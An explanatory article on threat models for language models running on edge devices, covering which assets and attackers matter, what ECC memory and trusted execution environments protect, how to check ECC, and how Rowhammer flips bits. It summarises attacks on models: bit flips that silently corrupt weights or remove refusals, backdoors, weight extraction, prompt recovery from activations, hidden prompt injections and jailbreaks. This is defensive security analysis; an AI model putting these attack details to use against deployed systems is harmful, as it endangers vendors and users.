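# Threat models for language models on edge devices: memory protection, secure enclaves and the defences servers are assumed to have

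## What is protected on an edge device, and from whom

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, calculating each fragment from billions of numbers called weights, which its developer set during training. Most people use such models over the internet, and the calculation happens on servers in a data centre. An edge device, such as a phone, laptop, workstation, vehicle computer or embedded board, does the same calculation close to the user. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security problems of such deployments, gives the usual reasons for running models this way. Organisations want to keep sensitive data on their own premises, get answers without a network delay and avoid depending on an outside supplier, and they have to comply with rules such as Europe's GDPR and the American health-records law HIPAA. The survey also counts a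 company's own servers as edge hardware. Those often have server-grade protections, so the survey's conclusions may not all apply to a phone.

Papers on these deployments often start by assuming that edge hardware is easier to attack than a server because it lacks certain protections. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which studies how a few changed bits can quietly ruin a model's answers, states, "Edge devices usually lack hardware protections such as error-correcting code (ECC) memory". *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly starts from the premise that models move to edge devices for privacy and are exposed there to bit flips and backdoors. This assumption is often paired with the claim that the device has no secure enclave, a sealed-off area of the processor. *SilentStriker* does not include that claim in its threat model, and it is doubtful for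 phones. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes Arm's TrustZone, a close relative of the enclave, as widely deployed on mobile devices. Intel, however, has dropped its SGX enclaves from consumer processors.

Servers face the threat as well. The attack scenarios in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) include phones and vehicles, but also cloud machines shared by several customers, where one customer's program might disturb another's memory. The label "edge" is therefore little help in judging a device's risk, and whoever assesses the device has to find out which protection is missing and which attack that protection would have stopped.

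### How a model sits in memory

A model is stored as a file on disk or flash, and software copies its weights into DRAM to run it. DRAM is the main memory of computers and graphics cards, and it holds each bit as an electric charge that the hardware must keep refreshing. An ordinary dense model uses nearly all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so the weights normally stay in memory while it runs. Wang and colleagues report that the weights of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, take about 8.1 GB when stored at eight bits each. They put the activations, which are the intermediate results of the calculation, at another 267 MB, and the key-value cache, which holds a working record of the conversation so far, at 64 MB.

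The cache was that small because the prompt had only 512 tokens. Huang and colleagues give its size in bytes as

2 × batch size × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bits per number ÷ 8.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each storing eight heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits a number. The formula therefore gives 128 KB per token, which matches the 64 MB. A conversation of 8,000 tokens fills about 1 GB with material derived from what the user typed. Huang and colleagues define the "heads" in the formula as attention heads. This model has 32 of those but stores keys and values for only eight, so entering 32 overestimates the cache fourfold.

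The memory the weights need, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Eight billion weights need 16 GB at 16 bits, 8 GB at eight bits and 4 GB at four. Wang and colleagues put the maximum memory of ordinary smartphones at 24 GB, which the model has to share with the operating system and every other app. This is why quantized models, which store each weight in only a few bits, are popular.

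All of this is normally unencrypted in memory. Encrypting the model file helps protect it on disk, but the program has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most mobile apps left their models unprotected and the rest encrypted only the file, so an attacker could still take the weights from memory.

### What a threat model states

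A threat model specifies what someone wants to protect, from which attackers, with what access, and under which assumptions about the machine. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), a study of damage from single changed bits, contains a fairly explicit one. The target is the copy of a local model file in the victim's DRAM. The attacker can run code on the machine remotely, knows which bits matter and where they are in physical memory, and can access that memory fast enough to disturb it. A reader can check each condition against a particular device, and if one doesn't hold, the attack fails as the paper describes it.

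Xu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture and all its weights, and who can already flip any bits he chooses. The white-box assumption is easily met when anyone can download the model, but it is a large assumption when the vendor keeps the weights secret, because the attacker has to steal the model before he can work out how to damage it.

### What ECC does

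A DRAM cell can lose its charge, and rapid repeated access to one row of cells can change bits in nearby rows, a fault called Rowhammer. In a bit-flip attack, an attacker provokes such faults to change chosen bits of a model's weights. Error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each block of data, typically eight for every 64 bits. The hardware calculates the check bits when it writes a block and checks the data against them when it reads the block back. The common form, SECDED, corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, with no guarantee for three or more. Engineers designed ECC for accidental errors, which make it worth having even without an attacker. It also helps against Rowhammer, because a provoked flip leaves the same mismatch as an accidental one. It doesn't stop a program from overwriting a weight in the ordinary way, because the hardware calculates new check bits for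 the new value, which then passes every later check. ECC also doesn't conceal the data.

### What a trusted execution environment does

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. An enclave is a TEE that protects one program or part of one, as SGX does. TrustZone isolates at a coarser level, giving the processor a secure state and a non-secure state, as Wang and colleagues explain. Android or Linux and ordinary apps run in the non-secure state, and a small separate operating system runs in the secure one. A memory controller blocks non-secure access to up to eight reserved regions, and similar rules govern which devices can access those regions. Many TEEs also offer attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which code runs inside. A vendor can use that evidence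 to release the key to an encrypted model only to a program it trusts.

A device can have a TEE without running its language model inside it. Vendors built the software around TrustZone for small jobs. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) says that commodity TEEs have too little secure memory and computing power to serve a whole language model on their own. Wang and colleagues built a prototype to get round those limits on one development board. On a phone whose maker has done no such work, the model may still be in ordinary memory even if the TEE is excellent.

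### Four assets

Keeping the weights secret matters to a vendor that has spent millions of dollars on training and does not publish them, but it does not matter for a model that anyone can download.

The weights have integrity if they are still the numbers the developer released. Open models need this as much as secret ones, because a model with altered weights may give wrong answers or stop refusing harmful requests while appearing to work.

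The user's private data includes prompts, replies, documents the model has read and the key-value cache. *AgenTEE* (2026), which deals with agents (models that use tools and take actions), also lists as confidential the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the agent's internal state. Huang and colleagues include the add-on produced when an organisation adapts a model to its own documents with a method such as LoRA. The training leaves the original weights unchanged and stores what the model learns in this add-on of a few megabytes, so a thief who wants the organisation's data can ignore the several gigabytes of original weights.

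Availability means that the model answers when someone needs it, at a tolerable speed and without flattening the battery.

Research has covered the four unevenly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. Half of the defence papers concerned theft of the model, which is the vendor's property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. Only one attack paper dealt with availability. Six dealt with adversarial inputs, which are crafted to make a model err, but the reviewers found no papers on defending against these. Their search terms did not name language models, and many of the studies concern small models in phone apps, so the proportions may differ for language models.

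### Five attackers

It is easiest to sort attackers by the access they have, because access decides which protection stands in their way.

- A prompt-only user can send text to the model and read the reply. The text may also come from a stranger, for instance as an instruction hidden in an email that the model has to summarise. Even this attacker can threaten the value of secret weights: Ding, Li and colleagues, in *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?*, recovered a substantial part of the behaviour of quantized models by choosing their queries well.
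- An unprivileged program, such as a malicious app, runs on the same machine without special rights. The operating system stops it from reading other programs' memory, but it shares the processor's caches and the DRAM with them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report a study in which timing the shared cache revealed a model's structure and made extraction up to 5.8 times more effective than a blind attempt.
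- Someone who controls the operating system can read and write all ordinary memory. In *Tessera* (2026), a test on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier board recovered every weight of three small neural networks through the system's own access to physical memory, with no exploit. The networks were far smaller than a modern language model, but the weights of a large model in the same memory would be equally readable.
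- The device's owner can usually gain control of the operating system, has the hardware on the desk, and can take as long as he likes.
- A thief or passer-by has physical access but may face a locked screen, and a passer-by may have only a few minutes.

Whether the device's owner counts as an attacker depends on whose interests the threat model serves. For a vendor that ships secret weights, the owner is the most likely attacker; Wang and colleagues name the "curious user" alongside the malicious app. For a clinic that runs an open model on its own laptops so that patient notes never leave the building, the owner is the party to protect. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) presents edge deployment as a trade-off that exposes the model to white-box attacks but leaks less user data to the cloud. The user gets that privacy at the vendor's risk, though the risk is small if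 the model is open, since hardly anything about it is secret.

Both situations can occur on one machine when a vendor's secret model handles the owner's private documents. A TEE that stops the owner from reading the weights may also stop them from seeing what the software does with their data. It is safer to write separate threat models for the vendor and the owner than one in which "the user" is sometimes the victim and sometimes the thief.

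### Where ECC and a TEE help

The table below lists the protections for each asset against each attacker. It assumes a favourable case, in which ECC covers the memory holding the weights and the model runs inside the TEE. An entry means that the protection makes the attack harder, but not necessarily impossible.

| Attacker | Secrecy of the weights | Integrity of the weights | Privacy of the user's data | Availability |
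|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only user | Neither | Neither (a prompt does not alter the weights) | Neither | Neither |
| Unprivileged program | TEE, if the operating system's own barrier fails | ECC, against Rowhammer | TEE, if the operating system's own barrier fails | ECC, against flips that wreck the output |
| Controller of the operating system | TEE | Both: TEE against overwriting, ECC against Rowhammer | TEE, for data that stays inside it | Neither |
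| Owner | TEE | TEE, where a vendor needs the model unaltered | TEE, where other people use the device | Neither |
| Thief or passer-by | TEE, in part | Both, in part | TEE, in part | Neither |

ECC appears in neither the secrecy column nor the privacy column. It repairs data and passes it to whatever software reads the memory, so the weights on a workstation with ECC are as easy to read as those on one without. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* cites earlier work that exploited Rowhammer on Android phones, and a program that uses flipped bits to take over the operating system can then read any data on the device. ECC may indirectly protect secrecy and privacy by blocking that takeover, but it does not stop an attacker who gained control in some other way. The premise that Xu and colleagues state therefore applies mainly to integrity.

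The top row also matters because a malicious prompt is valid input. ECC finds no error in the memory that holds it, and a TEE runs the model on it as it would on any other text. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to act against its safety training, produces a harmful answer without changing the weights. This would still be true if the same model ran on a server with every available hardware protection.

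Some of the entries for a TEE are weaker than they look. The ordinary operating system usually controls the keyboard and screen, so an attacker in that system may copy the user's text before it enters the TEE or after it comes out. In Wang and colleagues' design, the ordinary system also supplies the memory and schedules the work of the neural processor, the chip that speeds up the calculation. A hostile system could stop doing either, so the availability column does not list a TEE. The owner's row omits ECC because an owner may be able to fit different memory or change the machine's settings.

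Physical access weakens the bottom row. *After Wiretap and Battering RAM*, a talk by the security company Trail of Bits, covers attacks on Intel SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4 memory. The attacker attaches an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and the memory. The hardware vendors have confirmed that they will not patch the weaknesses. SEV-SNP is a server technology, so a server's advantage here comes partly from being kept in a locked room.

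### What quantization and partitioning change

The table takes the model as given, but a model on an edge device has usually gone through changes to make it fit. Huang and colleagues argue that these changes create weaknesses of their own, and call the result a "Security-Efficiency Paradox". Quantization is the commonest change. It divides each number *X* by a scale *S*, rounds the result, adds an offset *Z*, and cuts off anything outside the range that the few available bits can express:

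*X*<sub>q</sub> = clip(round(*X*/*S*) + *Z*, *q*<sub>min</sub>, *q*<sub>max</sub>).

Huang and colleagues say that quantization makes a model easier to damage by bit flips. One flipped bit in a four-bit weight can change its value by half or reverse its sign, while a flip in the mantissa of a 32-bit floating-point weight (the part that holds its digits) changes almost nothing. But the mantissa is the least harmful place to flip a bit in a floating-point number, which also has an exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight of 0.01 turns it into about 655, whereas a quantized integer weight cannot leave the range that its scale allows. Xu and colleagues also used more flips against four-bit models (100) than against eight-bit ones (50). Quantization changes which bits are dangerous, but it does not follow that fewer bits per weight always make an attack easier. Huang and colleagues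 list error-correcting codes (ECC) among the remedies for quantized models, and ECC would be sensible for unquantized models too.

They also argue that rounding errors can add up with a carefully built prompt and carry it past the model's refusals, which would strengthen the prompt-only user. Several of the same researchers put the matter more cautiously in a follow-up. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, write *S*(*f*) for some security property of a model, such as its resistance to jailbreaks, and define "security drift" as the difference between the original and the optimized version:

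Δ*S* = |*S*(*f*<sub>original</sub>) − *S*(*f*<sub>optimized</sub>)|.

In their account, the property may get worse, stay the same or improve. The formula takes the absolute value, so Δ*S* gives the size of the change but not its direction, which matters most for a threat model. The practical advice still holds. A good score on an ordinary benchmark does not show that the refusals are intact, and whoever ships a quantized model should test that version, not the original.

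Partitioning splits a model that is too large for the device. The device computes the first few layers and sends the activations to a stronger machine, which computes the rest. The activations are lists of numbers rather than readable text, but Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker who obtains them can train a small decoder to recover the prompt. After the second or third layer, the activations are still close to the original words and recovery is trivial. A cut near the end protects the prompt better but leaves the device with over 90 per cent of the work. Huang and colleagues call a cut in the middle the "worst of both worlds", which is hard to reconcile with their own account of the early layers. Adding random noise to the activations before sending them can hide the words, but they say noise strong enough to do so usually makes the output gibberish.

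A split of this kind adds whoever runs the second machine to the list of attackers. Encrypting the connection keeps out eavesdroppers, but the second machine has to decrypt the activations to work on them, and a TEE on the user's device cannot protect them there. Li and colleagues recommend treating the activations as sensitive data in their own right and protecting them with measures such as encryption in transit, integrity checks and TEEs. The clinic that kept its notes in the building would then have to ask what memory and processor protections the other machine has, and who can log in to it.

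## Finding out what memory protection a device has

The table's entries for ECC hold only if the device has ECC, it is switched on, and it covers the memory that holds the weights. Checking this takes some care, partly because manufacturers use "memory protection" and similar phrases for error correction, memory encryption and memory tagging, which have little in common.

### Error correction, encryption and tagging

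Error correction, as explained earlier, addresses accidental errors and the unprivileged program that uses Rowhammer.

With memory encryption, the processor encrypts data on its way to the DRAM and decrypts it on the way back, so a thief who removes the memory chips or taps the wires gets only ciphertext. Intel's Total Memory Encryption and AMD's Secure Memory Encryption work this way. Encryption alone doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the operating system, because programs on the machine still read their data as usual. It doesn't repair flipped bits either. The usual ciphers work on blocks of 16 bytes, which hold eight 16-bit weights or 32 four-bit weights, and one flipped bit in the stored ciphertext scrambles the whole block when the processor decrypts it. An attacker can therefore no longer set one weight to a value he chooses, but he can still wreck the model's output.

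Memory scrambling and disk encryption are easy to mistake for memory encryption. Many memory controllers scramble data by combining it with a fixed pattern, because long runs of ones or zeros cause electrical problems on the memory bus. *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the Intel servers it examined used the same pattern after every restart and even on different machines, so scrambling doesn't hide the data from someone determined to read it. As an example of disk encryption, NVIDIA's specification for the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for running AI models, lists "self-encryption" for the storage drive. The line for the main memory, which holds the weights while the model runs, mentions neither encryption nor ECC.

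Memory tagging addresses software bugs. With Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, each 16-byte block of memory has a four-bit tag, and so does each pointer (a value that refers to a place in memory). If the tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor raises an error. This can stop a malicious model file from making the program write past the end of a buffer, though a stray pointer with a random tag has a one in 16 chance of matching. Tagging does not detect Rowhammer, which involves no faulty pointer.

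Some phones are ahead of most servers in memory tagging. Google made it available to developers as an option on the Pixel 8 in 2023. Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in 2025. It builds on an enhanced version of Arm's tagging extension, and Apple keeps it on for the core of the operating system and many system processes. Most servers use x86 processors from Intel or AMD, which have long lacked an equivalent. A phone may therefore be better protected than a server against a bug in the program that runs the model, though it may be worse protected against flipped bits in the weights.

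### How ECC finds and repairs a wrong bit

An error-correcting code allows only some patterns of bits. The simplest example with the properties of SECDED stores a single bit as four copies, so that 0000 and 1111 are the only valid patterns. They differ in four places, which gives the code a distance of four. (The distance of a code is the smallest number of places in which any two of its valid patterns differ.) Suppose the hardware wrote 0000:

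- One flip produces 0001. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, and the hardware restores it.
- Two flips produce 0011, which is equally far from both valid patterns. The hardware can report an error but has no basis for a repair.
- Three flips produce 0111. The nearest valid pattern is now 1111, so the hardware "corrects" the last remaining good bit and returns the wrong value without a warning.
- Four flips produce 1111, which is valid, and the hardware finds nothing wrong.

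Four copies of everything would be absurdly expensive. Practical codes calculate each check bit from a different selection of the data bits. When the hardware checks a block, the pattern of mismatches among the check bits, called the syndrome, identifies the bit that flipped. With *r* check bits there are 2<sup>*r*</sup> possible syndromes. One of them has to mean "no error", and each of the *k* data bits and *r* check bits needs one of its own, so

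2<sup>*r*</sup> ≥ *k* + *r* + 1.

For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough, since they have 128 possible values and only 72 are needed: one for no error and one for a flip in each of the 71 bits. They give a distance of three, at which the hardware can repair any single flip but may mistake a double flip for a single one. An eighth check bit, which records whether the number of ones in the block is odd or even, raises the distance to four. Two flips leave that parity unchanged, but the other check bits no longer match the data, so the hardware can report an error it cannot repair. Three flips change the parity just as one does, so the hardware may flip a fourth bit that was correct.

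Eight check bits for every 64 data bits is an overhead of 12.5 per cent. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses which suggest that NVIDIA's workstation graphics cards store two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of only 6.25 per cent. The paper treats this as SECDED with one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data.

By the rule above, though, SECDED over 16 bytes (128 bits) needs nine check bits, one more than a single byte holds. SECDED over 32 bytes needs ten, which fit easily in two bytes, so the cards may check all 32 bytes as one block. If they check 16 bytes at a time, some double flips must be mistaken for single ones. The layout comes from outside analysis, so a threat model should not rely on these cards detecting every double flip.

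A code's distance also isn't enough to tell how the hardware will handle an error. Kamadan and colleagues worked out the code used in two generations of Intel server processors, Skylake and Cascade Lake, by recording traffic on the memory bus. The code has a distance of four, yet two bit flips were often enough to trigger a wrong correction. The likely reason is Single-Device Data Correction, a feature meant to keep the server running when a whole memory chip fails. To do that, the hardware must accept corrections that change several bits at once, and a double flip can resemble part of a larger error that needs such a correction. A server with ECC may therefore have weaker protection than textbook SECDED.

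### Where the check bits are

Manufacturers put ECC in several places, and a datasheet that just says "ECC" may refer to any of them.

| Kind | Where the check bits are | Which errors it can catch | What software can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-band ECC | Extra chips on the memory module | Errors in storage and on the way to the processor | Counts of repaired and unrepairable errors |
| In-band ECC | A reserved part of ordinary memory | Errors in storage and on the way to the processor | Counts of repaired and unrepairable errors |
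| On-die ECC | Inside each memory chip | Errors in storage only | Usually nothing |
| Link ECC | Sent along with the data | Errors on the way only | Varies; sometimes a count of errors |

Servers usually use side-band ECC, which sends the check bits alongside the data, so reading them takes no extra time. Kamadan and colleagues describe DDR4 server modules that widen the connection to the processor from 64 bits to 72 by using nine memory chips instead of eight, or 18 instead of 16. DDR5 modules have two channels of 32 data bits, each with four or eight extra bits, an overhead of 12.5 or 25 per cent.

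In-band ECC, also called inline ECC, needs no extra chips and is common on embedded boards. The memory controller, the part of the processor that reads and writes DRAM, sets aside some of the ordinary memory for check bits. This reduces the memory available for data and slows access, because the check bits travel over the same connection as the data. Texas Instruments (TI) interleaves the check bits with the data on its J7 processors, and gives guidance on applying ECC to different sections of memory. That could let a board maker protect the weights without losing capacity and speed to ECC on, say, video buffers.

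NVIDIA calls this kind of ECC, which the memory controller checks, "system-level" to distinguish it from on-die ECC. The term also fits side-band ECC.

On-die ECC mostly benefits memory makers, because it lets them sell chips even though more cells fail as they are packed more tightly. Kamadan and colleagues say it is common in DDR5 and in LPDDR4, a low-power memory for phones. DDR5 chips use eight check bits for every 128 data bits, which is enough to correct any single flip but one bit too few for SECDED. The chip normally doesn't report corrections to the processor, but GDDR7, a recent memory for graphics cards, can report the errors it finds to the memory controller. *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 departs from RTX 3090 Ti and RTX 4090*, an article on the hardware review site Notebookcheck, cites the standard and reports that GDDR7's on-die ECC corrects every single-bit error and detects every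 double error and 99.3 per cent of triple errors.

Link ECC does not protect against Rowhammer, because the memory chip calculates the check bits from whatever its cells contain when it reads them. If a bit has already flipped, the check bits match the wrong value. The same applies to the error detection in GDDR5 and GDDR6 graphics memory, which uses a checksum to detect a bad transfer and then repeats it. In a specification, "cyclic redundancy check" and "error detection and replay" refer to protection of data during transfer, not in the memory cells.

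### Which devices have it

The documentation gets patchier as the devices get smaller. For server memory there is a standard module, a firmware setting and a large literature. For NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras, the clearest statements are replies on the company's developer forum. A reply in *Do Jeston series have error correction code (ECC)?* says that among the AGX Orin modules only the industrial version has ECC for its DRAM. Another, in *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*, says that the smaller Nano doesn't have it. The Nano's processor cores do have hardware ECC, but it protects memory inside the processor, such as the caches, not the DRAM. According to a third post, *LPDDR5 16GB DRAM ECC?*, ECC is on by default on the industrial module, but this comes from a customer's question.

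The evidence on the DGX Spark is also a reply on NVIDIA's forum, in *DGX Spark ECC enabled prior to shipment*, where aniculescu (2025) wrote that ECC cannot be enabled on the machine. For NVIDIA's vehicle computers, there is official documentation. According to *DRAM Error-Correcting Code*, ECC is on by default in the safety version of the software for production vehicles, and off in the non-safety version unless a developer asks for it during installation.

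*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that ECC is off by default on desktop graphics cards with GDDR memory, such as the RTX A6000. Among consumer cards, Notebookcheck found a switch for ECC on the GeForce RTX 3090 Ti and 4090 but none on the newer 5090. AMD's December 2025 bulletin, also titled *GPUHammer*, says the company supports ECC for GDDR6 and lists Radeon products with that memory, but it does not state which of them have ECC. The list also includes the Radeon VII and RX Vega cards, which AMD sold with HBM2 instead, so it is a poor basis for a claim about any particular card.

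The last column of the table below shows whether the claim "edge devices lack ECC" is true for each device, where ECC means system-level ECC. The first two rows are data-centre hardware, for comparison.

| Platform | Memory type | Kind of ECC | State by default | Evidence from | Does it lack system-level ECC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel servers (Skylake, Cascade Lake) | DDR4 | Side-band | On | 2025 | No |
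| NVIDIA A100 and H100 cards | HBM2e, HBM3 | On-die, besides system-level ECC | On-die on | 2025 | No |
| Desktops and laptops with DDR5 | DDR5 | On-die; side-band only with ECC modules and a processor and board that support them | On-die on; side-band optional | 2025 | Usually |
| Phones | LPDDR4, LPDDR5 | On-die common; system-level undocumented | Undocumented | 2025, on-die only | Unknown |
| Apple silicon | LPDDR4X, LPDDR5 and later | Undocumented | Undocumented | None | Unknown |
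| GeForce RTX 3090 Ti and 4090 | GDDR6X | In-band | Optional | February 2025 | Only while switched off |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | On-die; no switch for system-level ECC | On-die on, but see below | February and July 2025 | Apparently |
| RTX A4000 to A6000 workstation cards | GDDR6 | In-band | Off, optional | 2025 and 2026 | Only while switched off |
| AMD Radeon cards with GDDR6 | GDDR6 | Available; models and kind unspecified | Undocumented | December 2025 | Depends on the model |
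| Jetson AGX Orin (standard) and Orin Nano | LPDDR5 | No system-level ECC | Not available | Forum replies | Yes |
| Jetson AGX Orin Industrial | LPDDR5 | System-level; layout undocumented | On, by a customer's account | Forum replies | No |
| NVIDIA vehicle computers | Varies by model | System-level; layout undocumented | On in production safety software, otherwise off | Undated manual | Not in production safety software |
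| DGX Spark | LPDDR5X | No system-level ECC | Not available | September 2025 | Yes |

The sources disagree about the RTX 5090. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues list it among the cards whose on-die ECC works by default. Five months earlier, Notebookcheck noted that on-die ECC is part of the GDDR7 standard but found it unclear whether the card's memory controller used it. NVIDIA's description of the GPU's architecture mentioned only a checksum for transfers. *GPUHammer* is probably right, since a memory chip can correct its own errors without help from the controller, but it doesn't establish whether the card uses the chip's error reports.

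The claim that edge devices lack ECC memory is therefore true of the DGX Spark and the ordinary Jetson Orin boards, but false of the industrial Jetson and of vehicles that run the production safety software. On workstation cards and two of the GeForce cards, the owner can turn ECC on or off. Xu and colleagues, quoted earlier, wrote that edge devices "usually" lack ECC memory. Most edge devices are phones, so their claim depends mainly on the row with the least documentation. It may well be correct, since phone makers have little reason to use battery and memory on system-level ECC, but someone assessing a particular phone can only record its protection as unknown and assume the worse case.

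The assumption that servers have ECC also needs checking. Lin and colleagues note in *GPUHammer* that Amazon's and Google's cloud services let customers turn ECC off on the graphics cards they rent. For *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues rented A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards from a cloud provider that did not let them enable ECC. Someone who owned the same card in a workstation could have enabled it with one command and a restart.

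### Why people switch it off

Turning on ECC reduces a graphics card's usable memory and speed. Lin and colleagues' *GPUHammer* reports a 6.5 per cent loss of memory. In its tests on an RTX A6000, ECC cut memory bandwidth by up to 12 per cent and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. On the RTX 4090, Notebookcheck saw usable memory drop from 24 GB to 22.5 GB, a 6.25 per cent loss. Performance fell by 6.4 per cent in a graphics benchmark and by about 5 per cent in a video game.

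For a language model, the lost memory can matter more than the lost speed. A model that just fits on a 24 GB card may no longer fit with ECC on. If it still fits, the lost 1.5 GB could have held the key-value cache for about 12,000 tokens of conversation with Llama-3-8B, at the 128 KB per token worked out earlier. The slowdown may also be near the upper end of the range when the card serves a single user, because it reads nearly all the weights for each token and memory bandwidth limits its speed. Even so, losing a tenth of the speed is a modest sacrifice on a machine that runs other people's programs.

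How much memory capacity and bandwidth ECC uses depends on the design. Side-band ECC doesn't reduce the advertised capacity, because it uses extra chips that the buyer has paid for. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its vehicle computers, side-band ECC also needs no extra bandwidth.

### How to check

The first step is to find out which memory holds the weights. A workstation may have side-band ECC on its main memory and an unprotected graphics card, and the ECC does not cover weights held on the card. When a model is too large for the card, the program running it often leaves some of the weights in main memory, so both memories need checking.

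On an ordinary PC or server running Linux, the command `dmidecode -t memory` lists a data width and a total width for each module. A data width of 64 and a total width of 72 indicate a module with side-band ECC, though DDR5 modules may show a total of 80. If the two widths are equal, the module has no side-band ECC, even if it is DDR5 memory advertised as having on-die ECC. The board may still ignore the extra bits, so it helps to confirm that EDAC, Linux's error-reporting system, has found the memory controller and is counting errors.

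On an NVIDIA card, the command to check ECC is `nvidia-smi -q -d ECC -i 0`, according to Hyperstack, a cloud company. The final number selects the card. The output has two lines, "Current" and "Pending", because a change takes effect only after a restart. If ECC has been turned on but the machine hasn't been restarted, only the "Pending" line will show "Enabled". According to NVIDIA's manual, changing the setting requires administrator rights, and the new setting persists.

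On Windows, the System Information window of the NVIDIA Control Panel shows a GPU's ECC state (NVIDIA, *To check the ECC state of your GPU*). A separate page of the panel changes the setting. The box on that page can be greyed out even when the card has ECC, because some cards cannot have it disabled and cards linked in a group must share a setting (NVIDIA, *Change ECC State*). Software that collects this information automatically should record both whether a card supports ECC and whether ECC is enabled, which are separate fields in NVIDIA's *NVAPI Reference Documentation* (2026).

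These reports can mislead. Hyperstack describes virtual machines on which the command to change ECC reports success and asks for a restart, but has no effect. It attributes the fault to a particular version of NVIDIA's driver. A user in *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell datacentrum ECC OFF* believes that this newer card reports ECC as off in graphics mode and on in computing mode, although the hardware works the same way in both. The user is unsure, and NVIDIA would have to confirm it, but an unexpected "off" on that card is worth checking.

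Embedded boards need more work, because a configuration file is not enough to show that ECC is working. The guide *i.MX 8M Plus Inline ECC function*, on the forum of the chip maker NXP, warns that the memory settings supplied for its evaluation board contain a line that appears to enable in-band ECC but does not work properly. Board makers have to generate new settings with a recent version of NXP's tool. For the Jetson AGX Orin Industrial, a reply in *How do I check or test Memory ECC feature on AGX Orin* points to a counter of single-bit errors, the only kind the module can repair. The count rises when the hardware repairs an error. Deliberately introducing an error and checking the counter gives better evidence than reading a setting.

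The error counters are worth monitoring after the initial check. On NVIDIA's workstation cards, a repaired error raises the count and the program keeps running. An error that the card detects but cannot repair stops every program on the card, which is then unusable until someone resets it. After the reset, the card replaces the damaged row of memory with a spare. Nine such errors in one bank of memory, or 512 across the card, mark the card as defective. Accumulating single-bit errors may come from failing hardware or from an attack, and an operator cannot tell which from the count alone. Any program on the machine can read the count of repaired errors without special rights, so an attacker can monitor it too.

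An error count of zero may mean that no errors have occurred, that ECC is off, or that the memory corrects errors on-die without reporting them.

### What NVIDIA's July 2025 notice covers

NVIDIA published its *Security Notice* (2025) in response to the *GPUHammer* research. As Sims summarises it in *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA advised users to make sure that system-level ECC is on. The advice covers workstation and data-centre products from the Volta, Turing, Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations, as well as Jetson. Hopper and Blackwell cards that have on-die ECC use it automatically.

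NVIDIA recommends ECC on all the products in the list, but the *GPUHammer* experiments produced flips on only one model, the RTX A6000. The list also includes Jetson, although the ordinary Orin modules have no system-level ECC to turn on. Sims's summary does not mention GeForce cards, so the owner of an RTX 4090 could easily miss that the driver offers the same protection.

The notice also uses "in-band" and "out-of-band" to describe how the card's ECC setting is checked, rather than where the check bits are. An in-band check goes through the computer's main processor, and an out-of-band check goes through a separate management chip, which many servers have and most edge devices do not. *GPUHammer* describes the A6000's check bits as "out-of-band" because they occupy a separate region of memory, although by Kamadan and colleagues' definition that is in-band ECC.

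Anyone who cites the 2025 notice should also cite the newer guidance NVIDIA issued in August 2026, after *GPUThor* had defeated ECC on an A6000. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, summarised the new guidance for its members and warned that system-level ECC is not a complete mitigation by itself.

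## Judging whether an attacker could flip bits in that memory

Missing ECC is a weakness only if an attacker can flip bits in the memory. That depends on the make and age of the chips, what else runs on the machine, and a defence inside the chips that manufacturers do not document. A device with ECC needs the same scrutiny, because researchers have got bit flips past ECC on Intel servers and on a workstation graphics card.

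### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A DRAM cell consists of a tiny capacitor and a transistor. Cells form rows of about 8 KB in DDR4 server modules and 1 to 2 KB in graphics memory, and thousands of rows make up a bank. To read any part of a row, the hardware has to open, or activate, the whole row. Each activation drains a little charge from the cells in nearby rows. This is normally harmless because the hardware refreshes every DDR4 row at least once every 64 milliseconds and every DDR5 row at least once every 32. But a program that activates one row (the aggressor) often enough between two refreshes of its neighbour (the victim) can drain a weak cell in the victim until it reads as the wrong value. The program never writes to the victim row, so the operating system's write permissions do not stop it.

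The refresh period limits how many activations fit in. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues give about 45 nanoseconds as the minimum time between two activations in a bank, and they measured a refresh period of 22 milliseconds on an RTX A6000. That leaves room for

22 ms ÷ 45 ns ≈ 490,000 activations.

The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit. *GPUThor* (Lin et al.) reports lowest thresholds of 12,300 to 15,800 on four workstation cards, and an attacker has time for more than 30 times that many activations.

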